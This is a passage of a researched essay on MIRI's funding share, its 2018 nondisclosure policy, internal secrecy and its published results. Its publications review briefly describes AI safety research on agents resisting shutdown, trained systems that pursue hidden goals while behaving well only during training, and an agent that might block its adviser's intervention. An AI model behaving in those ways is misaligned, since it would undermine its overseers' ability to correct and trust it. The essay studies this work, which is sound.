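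The most important question of definition is whether to count the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that opened in Washington in 2019 with $55M from Open Philanthropy. It advised the US government on new technologies and worked mainly on near-term questions about AI. Farquhar's rules would exclude most of that work. If all of the think tank's spending were counted, and it spent just a tenth of its grant in its first year, the high total would rise to $41M and MIRI's share would drop to 15%.

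### Why the share fell while the budget grew

MIRI's budget grew every year, but until 2017 spending by the rest of the field grew faster. Between 2014 and 2017, MIRI's spending rose by a factor of 2.2, while the rest of the field's rose about tenfold, from $0.8M to $8.4M on Farquhar's totals.

About two-thirds of the fall in MIRI's share came in 2016, when it dropped from 50% to 27%. The field spent $3.28M more that year than in 2015, and MIRI accounted for only $0.11M of the increase, or 3%. Universities accounted for $1.22M, industry for $0.90M and strategy for $0.57M. MIRI's share therefore fell because other people with money entered the field, not because anyone decided to take money away from MIRI.

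Some of the new industry spending paid for people already in the field. Farquhar noted that several key researchers had moved from MIRI, FHI and similar places to DeepMind and OpenAI. He warned that such moves raise spending even if the amount of research stays the same, and that the recorded cost of a lightly funded researcher who joined OpenAI might rise roughly tenfold. If so, MIRI's share of spending would understate its share of the research.

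This correction is probably small for MIRI. At the end of 2016, it had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75M, or $250,000 per fellow, not far below the $300,000 assumed for industry. The fellows earned much less than that, but the budget also covered MIRI's other costs. Of the total for MIRI and industry alone, MIRI had 50% to 64% of the full-time researchers and 52% of the money. The tenfold difference applies better to someone who had been working on a small grant with no institute to support.

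After 2017 the trend seems to have reversed. In the middle estimates, MIRI's share rose from 20% in 2018 to 25% in 2019, because its spending grew by 65% while everyone else's grew by 23%. MIRI accounted for about two-fifths of the field's spending growth that year. The rise in its share depends on the assumption that the companies' safety researchers increased from 15 to 20. It would disappear if they had increased to about 36, which would be very fast growth but can't be ruled out.

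It is less clear whether the share changed between 2017 and 2018, because the estimates up to 2017 and those from 2018 use different methods. Farquhar listed many small projects, while the later totals include only organisations for which Larks or a funder gave a figure. The later totals are therefore more likely to miss small recipients, which would overstate MIRI's share in 2018 and 2019. But the middle estimate of the total is at least $18M, so adding a missing $1M would lower the share by only about one percentage point.

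### Yearly, pooled and philanthropic shares

MIRI spent $16.2M over the whole period. Adding Farquhar's totals to the middle estimates for 2018 and 2019 gives $64.9M for the field, so MIRI's share of the total was 25%. It was 35% with the low estimates and 19% with the high ones.

The average of the six yearly shares is higher, at 33%, because it gives 2014, when the whole field spent less than $2M, as much weight as 2019. Pooling gives every dollar the same weight, and two-thirds of the spending was in 2018 and 2019. The pooled figure is the right one for judging what all the money of those six years bought, but the yearly figures better reflect what a newcomer to the field would have found in a given year. In 2014 that was MIRI and FHI and almost nothing else, even though those early budgets hardly affect the six-year total.

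Pooling also hides how MIRI's share changed over time. The share was 25% over the six years and about 25% in 2019, but it had fallen steeply and then probably recovered to reach that 2019 level. For an argument about whether theory crowded out experiments early on, the relevant years are 2014 and 2015, when MIRI's share was about twice the pooled figure.

Donors could choose between MIRI and CHAI but had no practical way to pay for a safety researcher at Google, so the relevant comparison for them leaves out industry. Of the money that donors and universities provided, MIRI spent 54% in 2014, 64% in 2015, 36% in 2016 and 30% in 2017, using Farquhar's smaller total for 2017. The middle estimates are 29% for 2018 and 37% for 2019. Growth in the companies' spending kept MIRI's share of the whole field to about a quarter in 2019.

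*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, implies a much lower philanthropic share. It estimates that effective altruist funding for work on risks from AI was $40M in 2019. MIRI's spending that year equaled 15% of that. The middle estimate above includes only $16M of spending outside industry, so either one of the two figures is far off or they measure different things.

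They do measure different things. 80,000 Hours took a yearly average of the grants Open Philanthropy awarded between 2017 and 2019, because Open Philanthropy often pays for three years or more at once. In a growing field, the grants awarded in a year exceed the money spent. The $55M for the think tank in Washington would explain most of the gap if Open Philanthropy's records listed it under AI. It alone would add $18M a year to the average, although the think tank could have spent very little of it by the end of 2019.

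The rest of the $40M is partly guesswork. 80,000 Hours assumed that donors other than Open Philanthropy gave $30M a year for work on the long-term future and for building the effective altruism movement, and divided this among causes based on its impressions. It described all its figures as extremely rough and had not checked them with the people involved.

For a fair comparison, the numerator should also be money received rather than money spent. ProPublica's figures for contributions to MIRI average $5.3M a year from 2017 to 2019, or 13% of the $40M. The comparison is still inexact because 80,000 Hours left out donors who did not give explicitly as effective altruists, and some of MIRI's cryptocurrency donors may have been among them.

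MIRI's share also depends on how funders categorize their grants. Open Philanthropy lists its 2019 grant to MIRI under risks from advanced AI. It lists $4.8M for 80,000 Hours under a separate heading for building capacity to work on global catastrophic risks, although 80,000 Hours spent part of its effort advising people to go into AI safety. If some of that money counts as AI safety spending, MIRI's share of philanthropic funding was even lower.

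MIRI's share falls to about a tenth if the broadest figures are combined. Adding the high estimate for industry to the $40M gives $58M, and MIRI's $6.05M is 10% of that. But this total mixes grants that recipients had not yet spent with salaries that companies had already paid, and it probably includes a large policy centre whose work Farquhar would mostly have left out. MIRI's share is even smaller when measured by people. 80,000 Hours estimated from a survey that about 430 of the most engaged effective altruists were working on AI in 2019, and MIRI's staff of 30 would be 7% of them. That group includes anyone who reported working on the problem, whether or not they did research, so the percentage is weak evidence of who was producing results.

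The best measure of what kind of research the field paid for is spending in the year the work was done, including industry and excluding near-term policy. By that measure, MIRI's share was near half at the start of the period and probably between a fifth and a quarter from 2017 on. These figures cover MIRI's whole budget, only part of which paid for theory.

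## What the 2018 policy said and the reasons for it

MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy on 22 November 2018, in a long post that also described its new research and invited engineers to apply for jobs. Nate Soares wrote that from then on most results found at MIRI would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". When MIRI did release a result, it would usually be because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so. It called research under this rule "nondisclosed-by-default". Other staff wrote parts of the post, but Soares endorsed all of it and said that many of its ideas came largely from him.

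The rule broke with normal practice in AI, where researchers routinely post papers to a free public repository before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction so far to worries about openness in potentially dangerous research.

### What the rule covered

The policy made nondisclosure the default, but MIRI could still release a result to everyone or only to a chosen group, such as another safety team that kept its work closed. In the announcement, Soares discussed the new work's aims and general methods but held back the technical details.

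MIRI set no date or condition that would oblige it to publish, so the policy was not an embargo. If nobody at MIRI made a decision about a result, it stayed internal. Soares accepted that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI to do any good, but he warned that the delays could be very long.

MIRI had withheld individual results before. Larks knew of at least one from 2010 that MIRI had decided not to publish for similar reasons and, as far as Larks knew, had never released. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member who ran the Center for Applied Rationality, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before publishing it. In those cases MIRI would publish unless it found a reason not to, but after November 2018 it needed a reason to publish. The change matters most for ordinary results with no obvious danger or benefit,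 which MIRI could publish under the old practice but kept internal under the new one.

The rule's scope is less clear. Soares wrote of "most" results at MIRI without listing programmes. He described agent foundations as a continuing focus alongside the new research directions, but mentioned only the new directions when he discussed the harm to outside collaboration. This suggests that MIRI had mainly the new directions in mind. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris, one of the computer scientists MIRI had hired, described most of his technical work as nondisclosed-by-default.

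Larks read the rule more broadly than the announcement stated it. A year earlier, Larks had understood that secret research would largely add to MIRI's existing programmes, but now thought that all of those programmes had become essentially secret. Edward Kmett, the Haskell developer, said his own research would stay open.

MIRI began withholding many of its results in early 2017, before it announced the policy. Jessica Taylor, who left that year, also remembers it becoming very secretive around then. In December 2017, MIRI listed "research closure" among the features a project would need to build AGI safely. In the same document, MIRI said it aimed to share its insights with leading AI developers, so it still expected to share a fair amount outside the organization. Soares wrote in November 2018 that MIRI had recently decided on a general rule, but he did not say when.

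### Whether work on alignment could speed up AI

Soares wanted only to explain his thinking about the decision, and did not claim that his reasons would persuade every rational reader. Some of his reasons concern the danger of publishing, and others how fast MIRI could work if it didn't publish.

The danger comes from the kind of result MIRI sought, which Soares called "deconfusion". He meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. In his view, the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. MIRI hoped to find similarly clear concepts for what it means for a machine to optimise something, and what it means to aim such a machine at a chosen task.

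A clear concept may or may not help someone who only wants more powerful AI. Soares explained the difference with two examples from mathematics.

The harmless example is interval arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, which introduces small errors into long calculations. A program that uses interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of a single value. Given a number between 2 and 3, it might report that the square root lies between 1.41 and 1.74. The method took careful thought about rounding to invent, and it guarantees that the true answer lies within the bounds, which ordinary computer arithmetic can't do. But it doesn't make any calculation faster, so nobody could use it to train a bigger neural network. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

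His other example is probability theory. It was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms, even though it can't classify images on its own and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. If MIRI's insights turned out to play a similar role, publishing them might help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to align it.

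Soares claimed only that the second case was plausible, but some readers doubt even that. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) discusses Kwa's time at MIRI, from September 2022 to September 2023. His team kept ideas to itself because it thought Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking was good for both alignment and capabilities. The team feared that this way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up OpenAI's work. A commenter called this an extraordinary thing to believe.

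Kwa replied with odds he called very rough. He gave a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful at all. If it was, he gave a 15% chance that it would spread even if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to lots of people without publishing. That put the chance of harm between about 2% and 8%. He had once been more confident in some of the team's methods and would have said 45% for usefulness, which puts the chance of harm between about 7% and 22.5%. Kwa concluded that the team hadn't had enough evidence for its fear and should have shared more.

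These odds are about conversations in 2022 and 2023, and the results MIRI withheld in 2018 may have been more or less dangerous. But the calculation shows that Soares's argument against publishing is stronger for people who expect the research to succeed. Someone who thinks MIRI's work is a dead end will see little reason to hide it. In the same discussion, Soares said he thought it possible that he had ideas that could speed up AI, but that this was very different from being confident that any of them worked, since most ideas don't.

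The danger also depends on how AGI arrives. Soares granted that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's results would probably come too late to influence it, and hiding them would matter less. But people at MIRI disagreed about how much time was left, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

In *On MIRI's new research directions*, Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in AI safety, where a reader, rk, asked about something similar. If AGI needs new fundamental insights, people who find them should share them cautiously. If existing methods are enough, as Christiano thought possible, research on aligning systems built with them doesn't carry the same risk. rk thought one could coherently support both MIRI's secrecy and other people's open research. On this reading, Soares's argument supports secrecy in MIRI's own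 line of work but doesn't bear on whether a team studying ordinary neural networks should publish.

### Whether anyone can tell which results are dangerous

Soares thought MIRI couldn't pick out the dangerous results and publish the rest, because nobody knows what ideas will follow five or ten years after a given insight. He concluded that MIRI should hold results back while it found out where they led.

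Donald Hobson, another LessWrong commenter, agreed that MIRI shouldn't broadcast its discussions, since someone might come up with a dangerous idea in the middle of one. He suggested putting material online once MIRI understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe. He and Soares differ mainly over how soon MIRI could be that confident. Hobson seems to expect it fairly early, at least for some topics, while Soares expected it to take years.

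Waiting helps only if MIRI learns something about the danger in the meantime, and a couple of dozen people working privately may not discover what thousands of machine-learning researchers would do with an idea. The uncertainty could then last as long as the secrecy. Soares didn't address this, but he did acknowledge a related problem, that the longer MIRI waits, the less time others have to build on a result and the more likely they are to find it independently.

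### Thinking without an audience

Soares's next reason would hold even if none of the results were dangerous. He wrote that many MIRI researchers, himself included, often flinched away from new ideas because it took a lot of effort to work out whether those ideas could speed up AI. He suspected that the ideas they were avoiding included most of the deep ones.

MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would get out without a long and irritating approval process, if at all. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. The policy extended this arrangement to most of MIRI's work. Researchers could share an idea with colleagues first, and MIRI would worry about its safety only before sharing it more broadly. Soares thought this helped even when the worry later looked silly.

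The evidence for this is what researchers said about their own thinking. Soares didn't report how many retreats MIRI held or compare their results with those of ordinary weeks. But people outside MIRI also recognised the problem. The commenter Davidmanheim compared it to biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea. In his experience, keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses has a real drawback.

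Ben Pace, also commenting on LessWrong, found the policy sensible for a different reason. He had been reading about concentration, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of working alone in the 1940s with giving him the confidence to follow his own questions. Soares made a similar point about how much people think about how their work will look to others, and compared MIRI to startups that operate in secret, but he considered this a minor benefit of the policy.

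Fear of looking foolish may have mattered more than he thought. Researchers talking in private stop worrying about both danger and embarrassment, and they don't separate the two in their reports. If embarrassment was the main worry, MIRI could have kept the discussions private and still published the good ideas afterwards. Keeping the results internal as well makes sense only if fear of the consequences was holding people back.

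### Whether outsiders lost much

Soares also thought outsiders would miss little. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages that few people could use. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations that any physicist could learn. Soares thought MIRI was still at the notebook stage and that other scientists could reasonably wait for the equations. He added that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them, so they probably weren't getting much from the papers anyway.

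He was thinking mostly of established researchers. Hobson pointed out that many of the people who will eventually solve the problem are still students. They read MIRI's work to find out whether they suit the field, and those who join will already have spent years thinking along the right lines. Hobson thought these readers would accept rough notes if papers took too long to write. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI system does, expected to be frustrated if the work duplicated insights MIRI already had, but understood the decision and thought it might be for the best.

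Duplication can be useful. John Maxwell, another commenter, described a NASA practice of having three teams build the same software independently and letting the three programs vote, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Separate safety teams might likewise catch each other's errors, but they would have to compare results at some point, which MIRI had not promised to do.

Maxwell also thought that MIRI used the word "optimization" to mean both finding the highest or lowest value of a function and acting on the world to bring about what one wants. In his view, the algorithms for the two have little in common. Whether or not he was right, he was an outsider offering free criticism of one of MIRI's central concepts, which he could do because Soares had explained the concept in public.

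Writing up results also takes time, which Soares preferred that researchers spend on research. He complained that no AI journal or conference wanted papers whose main message was that their authors had become a bit less confused about something. He thought his own papers had explained their purpose badly because he wrote them for academic publication.

This is a reason to write fewer papers, but it doesn't explain why MIRI should keep existing notes and programs internal. Soares's own example also weakens his argument. He wrote that "Logical Induction" made its authors less confused as they wrote it. If that is typical, MIRI loses some of its research when it stops writing papers, because its goal is to become less confused.

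### Useless and dangerous at once

Soares's arguments seem to conflict. If outsiders can do so little with MIRI's results, it's hard to see how they could use them to build dangerous AI.

He would have to answer that the two claims are about different times and so don't contradict each other. A result can be useless to nearly everyone today and still be the start of something dangerous. Probability theory was no use in 1700 to anyone who wanted to sort photographs, but centuries later it became part of the foundation of machine learning. The claim of little use even strengthens the case for secrecy, because if outsiders lose almost nothing when a result is hidden, then even a small danger is enough to justify hiding it.

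A result becomes dangerous in much the same way that it becomes useful, when somebody outside MIRI spends years developing it. If hardly anyone will do that, publishing does little harm or good, but if a few people will, secrecy has deprived Hobson's students and TurnTrout of something valuable. To justify secrecy on balance, one has to believe that the people who pick the idea up will do more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Kwa's team had a specific version of this worry. It thought it had little chance of a big success in alignment, perhaps because it was inexperienced, while sharing its ideas carried a fixed chance of speeding up AI whether or not the project succeeded. In that case the project could easily do more harm than good.

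Soares's better argument is that MIRI can publish a hidden result later but can't take back a published one. This favours waiting when MIRI is unsure whether to publish. But the argument is weaker the faster a hidden result loses its value, and Soares believed that MIRI was in a great hurry.

### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares listed the policy's drawbacks and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people. It would get less scientific feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. Donors would have less information when deciding whether the work deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relations with other people.

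He planned to work hard on the hiring problem. He wasn't very worried about slowing down researchers outside MIRI, but he called the loss of collaboration with the few who shared its interests a real drawback and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job. He expected MIRI to bear the full effect of the remaining drawbacks.

These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018, money was less of a constraint, and MIRI no longer saw outreach as its particular strength, because many other people had been doing it since a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico drew leading AI researchers into the subject. Soares thought most research motivated by AGI safety was by then a form of outreach, because many researchers chose technical problems partly to attract others to the field. He gave no count to support this. Pace thought the policy was very bad for building the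 field but made sense for an institute that had decided to leave field-building to others.

In return, Soares expected a significant net gain in the speed of MIRI's research, but evidence of that gain is hard to find. In the comments on its fundraiser seven years later, MIRI (2025) said its research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had resulted in essentially nothing. By then MIRI had also decided that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. The push's failure doesn't prove that secrecy slowed it down, since most speculative projects fail anyway, but it left no published result to support the claim that the policy sped up research.

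### Secrecy inside MIRI

Taylor (2021), a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, gives the most detailed account of how secrecy worked among the staff in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, though she describes the period before the general rule. She connects the secrecy with a growing belief in early 2017, shared by MIRI's leaders, that AGI might be close. This fits only part of Soares's argument. If AGI is close, researchers have a good reason to save time on explanations, but by his own reasoning publishing is also less dangerous.

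Taylor wrote that many of her colleagues worked on secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told her and other researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also wrote that someone discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the question openly would bring AGI closer. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

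Soares remembered the origin of the arrangement differently. In his account, various researchers wanted to do closed research but got stuck on what exactly was private. They agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and direction secret, but were unsure about the list of people working on it. He told them to come to him if they had trouble, mainly so that they would stop debating the question and get back to work. Taylor replied that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She had complained about it and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered the rule, but said Yudkowsky had not disputed it in a recent conversation.

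Some details may be unreliable, since Taylor and Soares were both recalling events from about four years earlier. Taylor (2021), in *Occupational Infohazards*, also described an exchange that implied MIRI already knew how to build an AGI. Soares denied claiming this and recalled saying, in exasperation, that for all anyone knew the missing insights were already in the published literature and only needed someone to put them together. Taylor edited her post in response. Another participant in the discussion thought she had misread people often enough that readers should distrust her summaries of what they said. The two accounts are still fairly close on the rule about not asking. Taylor and Soares agree that MIRI had secret projects whose membership could itself be private, but they differ over who wanted that and how firm the rule was.

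Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017, and in the second post she named MIRI's secrecy as one of several contributing causes. Others disputed her account of the causes. She also argued, without relying on anyone's memory, that the secrecy hid the information needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary. This applied to researchers inside MIRI as well as to the public.

Some readers thought that secrecy between colleagues defeated its own purpose. One argued that if MIRI's staff understood the dangers better than anyone, they should be able to talk to each other without asking an executive. Another answered that armies and intelligence agencies routinely tell people only what they need for their work, to limit the damage from mistakes. That is a fair defence of restricting information in general, but it fits badly with Soares's reasons for the 2018 policy, which was supposed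 to let researchers share ideas with colleagues first and check them for danger later. Either MIRI had dropped the rule about not asking by the time he wrote, or its practice conflicted with his argument.

Kwa's experience four years after the announcement suggests that staff could also be stricter than anyone had asked. He first wrote that not sharing Soares's ideas was a condition of working with him. He then corrected this, saying that Soares had insisted on it in only a couple of cases, but that the team preferred to get his view before sharing anything. Soares replied that he had made the agreement with a colleague, Vivek, and that the team members owed their confidentiality to Vivek and to Vivek's judgement. He said he had tried to tell the whole team this, but conceded the message might not have got through. Another commenter had heard from a few people that MIRI's confidentiality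 norms had harmed them, and that some had found the norms fairly paralysing.

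## What MIRI published and what is known of the rest

MIRI published much less after 2016 than before, although it spent much more. Its publications list, as of June 2026, has 17 papers for 2014, 14 for 2015, 12 for 2016, 7 for 2017, 2 for 2018 and 3 for 2019. That is 43 papers for the first three years, when MIRI spent $4.4M, and 12 for the next three, when it spent $11.8M.

Nearly all of these papers consist of proofs, formal models or conceptual arguments. A few are empirical, such as a 2014 study of famous predictions about AI and a 2017 survey of AI researchers, but none of the 55 seems to be based on experiments with trained machine-learning systems.

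The list is a crude measure of output. It has two papers from 2014 on the same result about cooperation and three entries for logical induction. It also includes papers on embryo selection, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons. Without the repeats and the papers on these other subjects, the list has 38 papers for the first three years and 11 for the next three, which is about as steep a drop as in the full list.

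The list also omits most blog and forum posts. In a review of its work in 2020, MIRI (2020) picked out about 20 write-ups by its researchers and associates, but the list has only one paper for that year. MIRI's researchers probably explained more of their thinking in 2018 and 2019 than appears in the five papers listed for those years.

### The main results

The table lists each piece of work under the year it first appeared. *Embedded Agency* is under 2018 because MIRI's *Revisions*, a record of changes to its papers, traces it to slides and blog posts from that year. MIRI itself lists the paper under 2019.

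| Year | Work | Main result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Robust Cooperation on the Prisoner's Dilemma* | Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate safely | Proof |
| 2014 | *Corrigibility* | Several simple ways of making an agent accept shutdown fail | Formal model |
| 2015 | *Reflective Oracles* | Idealised reasoners can model each other without paradox | Proof |
| 2015 | *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | A way to reason about a proof system inside that system | Proof and non-ML software |
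| 2016 | *Logical Induction* | A way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements | Proof |
| 2016 | *Quantilizers* | Choosing at random among good actions limits the harm from a faulty goal | Proof |
| 2017 | *Functional Decision Theory* | A rule for choosing when others can predict the choice | Conceptual argument |
| 2018 | *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* | Four ways in which a measure fails once people optimise for it | Conceptual argument |
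| 2018 | *Embedded Agency* | A map of the problems facing an agent that is part of its world | Conceptual argument |
| 2019 | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Training can produce a system with goals of its own | Conceptual argument |
| 2019 | *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* | An agent can learn to avoid irreversible mistakes by deferring to an adviser | Proof |

The cooperation result illustrates how MIRI worked in 2014. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Mihály Bárász and his co-authors replaced the players with programs that can read each other's code. One program cooperates only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two copies of this program will each find that proof and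 cooperate, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. A program that always betrays can't take advantage of this one, because there is no proof that the betrayer will cooperate, so it is betrayed in return.

Those programs had unlimited time to search for proofs. Andrew Critch extended the result in 2016 to programs with limited resources, and *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published his paper in 2019. MIRI did not announce the publication until its *December 2020 Newsletter*. A publication date can fall years after the research, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single year's count.

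Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers is one MIRI idea that somebody else tested. An agent that searches for the best possible action may find one that scores well only because its goal contains a mistake. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top tenth of the actions a person might plausibly take, so it rarely does anything bizarre. Larks reviewed a 2019 paper by Ryan Carey, listed under FHI, that tried the technique in experiments. The technique improved true performance reasonably well, though it sometimes did worse than imitating people.

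Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, addresses a philosophical puzzle in which a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1M if the predictor expected the person to leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best effects, which here means taking both boxes, because the predictor has already filled them. People who follow this theory usually get only $1,000.

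Yudkowsky and Soares argued that the predictor must in effect have worked through the same decision procedure as the person. The person should therefore ask which output of that procedure would have the best results everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's head, and so leave the $1,000 and collect the million. The situation is less far-fetched for software, since anyone with a copy of a program can predict it by running it. But the theory is incomplete, because it requires asking what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different answer from the one it gives, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about that.

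Larks read two critiques of the theory by academic philosophers in 2019 and thought both rather missed the point. But they persuaded Larks that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work they criticised. Secrecy had probably worsened the researchers' isolation from academic philosophy. In MIRI's favour, *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a related paper by Soares and Ben Levinstein.

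MIRI also graded its own progress. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Soares and his colleague Scott Garrabrant rated each area of research from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), based mostly on its most important result that year. Work on modelling the world, which includes logical uncertainty, got a 5 in 2015 and 2016 but a 2 in 2017. Decision theory got a 3 in all three years. Work on building agents that people can trust with a task got a 3 in 2015 and a 4 in 2016 and 2017.

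MIRI judged that its agent foundations work produced no result on the scale of logical induction in 2017 but otherwise continued about as before. These grades cover unpublished work that MIRI expected to write up, but exclude anything it did not plan to make public soon. They can't be used to assess the new research directions, the software-heavy programme that MIRI began that year.

### The thin years

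Larks concluded at the end of 2018 that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, and named some exceptions. The main one was *Embedded Agency*, by Garrabrant and Abram Demski. The others were a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about Christiano's plan for building safe AI, a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky comparing alignment to rocketry, and Demski's illustrated explanation of some results about logical induction. MIRI's researchers had also co-written a few papers led by other organisations.

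*Embedded Agency* compares the way researchers usually model an agent to someone playing a video game, who is outside the game, sees it through a screen and acts on it only through a controller. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on, which raises four problems. It has to choose between actions although it may be able to predict its own choice. It has to model a world bigger than itself. It may need to build or become a more capable agent that it can trust. Its own parts may work against each other. Larks found the piece very intuitive, but thought it had little to teach anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers.

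"Essentially nothing" is therefore a harsh description of MIRI's writing in 2018 but close to right about new technical results. MIRI lists two papers for the year. Garrabrant wrote one, on Goodhart's law, with David Manheim, who was not on MIRI's staff. Stuart Armstrong, an FHI researcher and MIRI research associate, wrote the other with Sören Mindermann. They showed that an observer can't work out what irrational people want just by watching them, even if the observer prefers simple explanations, because almost any behaviour fits almost any set of wants if the observer can also assume any biases.

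Larks blamed the nondisclosure policy. MIRI announced the policy only in November, but by then had been withholding results for well over a year, so this explanation is possible. Another reason may be that MIRI was also spending its researchers' time on growth, which it named alongside research as its main focus in 2018.

MIRI's published record improved somewhat in 2019 with *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others. The paper examines what could go wrong when a training process finds a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The usual analogy is with evolution, which selected for having descendants and produced people who use birth control. Training might likewise produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for, and that behaves as intended during training but not later. The paper discusses conditions that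 make this more likely, such as varied environments, but contains no experiments. Larks called it excellent. MIRI said that Garrabrant thought it comparable in importance to *Embedded Agency* as an account of what makes alignment hard, and that writing it had clarified MIRI's own thinking.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* studies how an agent can learn by trial and error when some mistakes are permanent. Guarantees of good performance in trial-and-error learning usually assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, so it can safely try everything. In Kosoy's model, the agent can hand a decision to an adviser who avoids permanent mistakes and has some chance of choosing the best action. She proved that an agent can learn this way with only a limited shortfall from the best possible performance. Larks noted that the proof does not cover an agent that tries to stop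 the adviser from intervening.

MIRI lists five papers for 2018 and 2019. Garrabrant co-wrote three, and the other two came from Kosoy and Armstrong, both research associates. Demski and Hubinger were the only other staff among the authors, and Hubinger was still MIRI's newest researcher in December 2019. Most of the research team, which grew to about 20, is not named on any of the papers.

### What MIRI disclosed about the new research directions

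The rest of the team's work is known only in outline. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) described the new directions as very preliminary and noted that they might help people build more capable AI. The fullest account is in the post that announced the nondisclosure policy, where Nate Soares traced the directions to separate ideas of his own, Yudkowsky's and Benja Fallenstein's. Fallenstein had started on a predecessor in about 2015, without knowing whether her intuitions would work out.

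The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method used to train modern neural networks. A computer measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, slightly changes each of the network's many numbers in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. The method works on a wide range of problems, but nobody designs the resulting network, and it is very hard to tell how it reaches its answers. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would apply about as broadly and whose workings people could understand from the start. It was not trying to beat machine learning on speed or ease of use. Soares expected most outsiders to see no practical interest in the work, and warned that its algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon.

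MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be transparent without going back to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write symbols and rules by hand. It wanted to experiment with alignment problems that it considered deeper than any yet put into a computer environment. Soares didn't name these problems, but he gave one example of a question the work might answer, which was whether there is any loophole-free way to cap how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser.

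MIRI built software to test its researchers' intuitions, and tools for repeating the process quickly. Soares saw this as a new approach to the same confusions that agent foundations research addressed. He told readers that if they weren't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory, they probably wouldn't like the new work either.

The choice of Haskell as a programming language fits this description. Each piece of a Haskell program has a type, which records what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. Before the program runs, the compiler checks that the types fit together and rejects the program if they don't. Type theory, the mathematics behind this, also includes systems with dependent types, in which a type can express a property, such as that a function always returns its list in sorted order. A program that passes the check then amounts to a proof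 of that property. MIRI told applicants in 2019 that experience with such systems would help.

Much of MIRI's programming was closer to mathematics than the word "experiment" suggests. Soares promised engineers that they could easily tell how they were doing, because their code would either pass the compiler's check or fail, and they would either have a proof or not. A machine-learning researcher would more likely judge progress by how well a trained model scored on new data. Shlegeris, who worked on MIRI's programming, described his part as thinking about various kinds of maths and implementing things related to it.

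The work had produced little that an outsider could have checked, even in private. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that people had to judge its value mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

Soares did mention one concrete result, a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which he had come across while working on the new directions. The problem is part of the agent foundations agenda and concerns an agent that wants to build a successor and prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the agent must prove that its own rules are sound, and standard results in logic show that no consistent system of the relevant kind can do this. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

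MIRI (2018) told donors that month that this paper and one on "the inner alignment problem" would be bigger than its recent public results. The second came out the following June as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. MIRI's list includes a 2014 report by Soares on tiling agents, but the paper he promised in 2018 had not appeared there by June 2026. If he never released it, MIRI failed to publish even a result it had decided was safe to share, perhaps simply because he was spending little time writing papers.

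### The people who did the work

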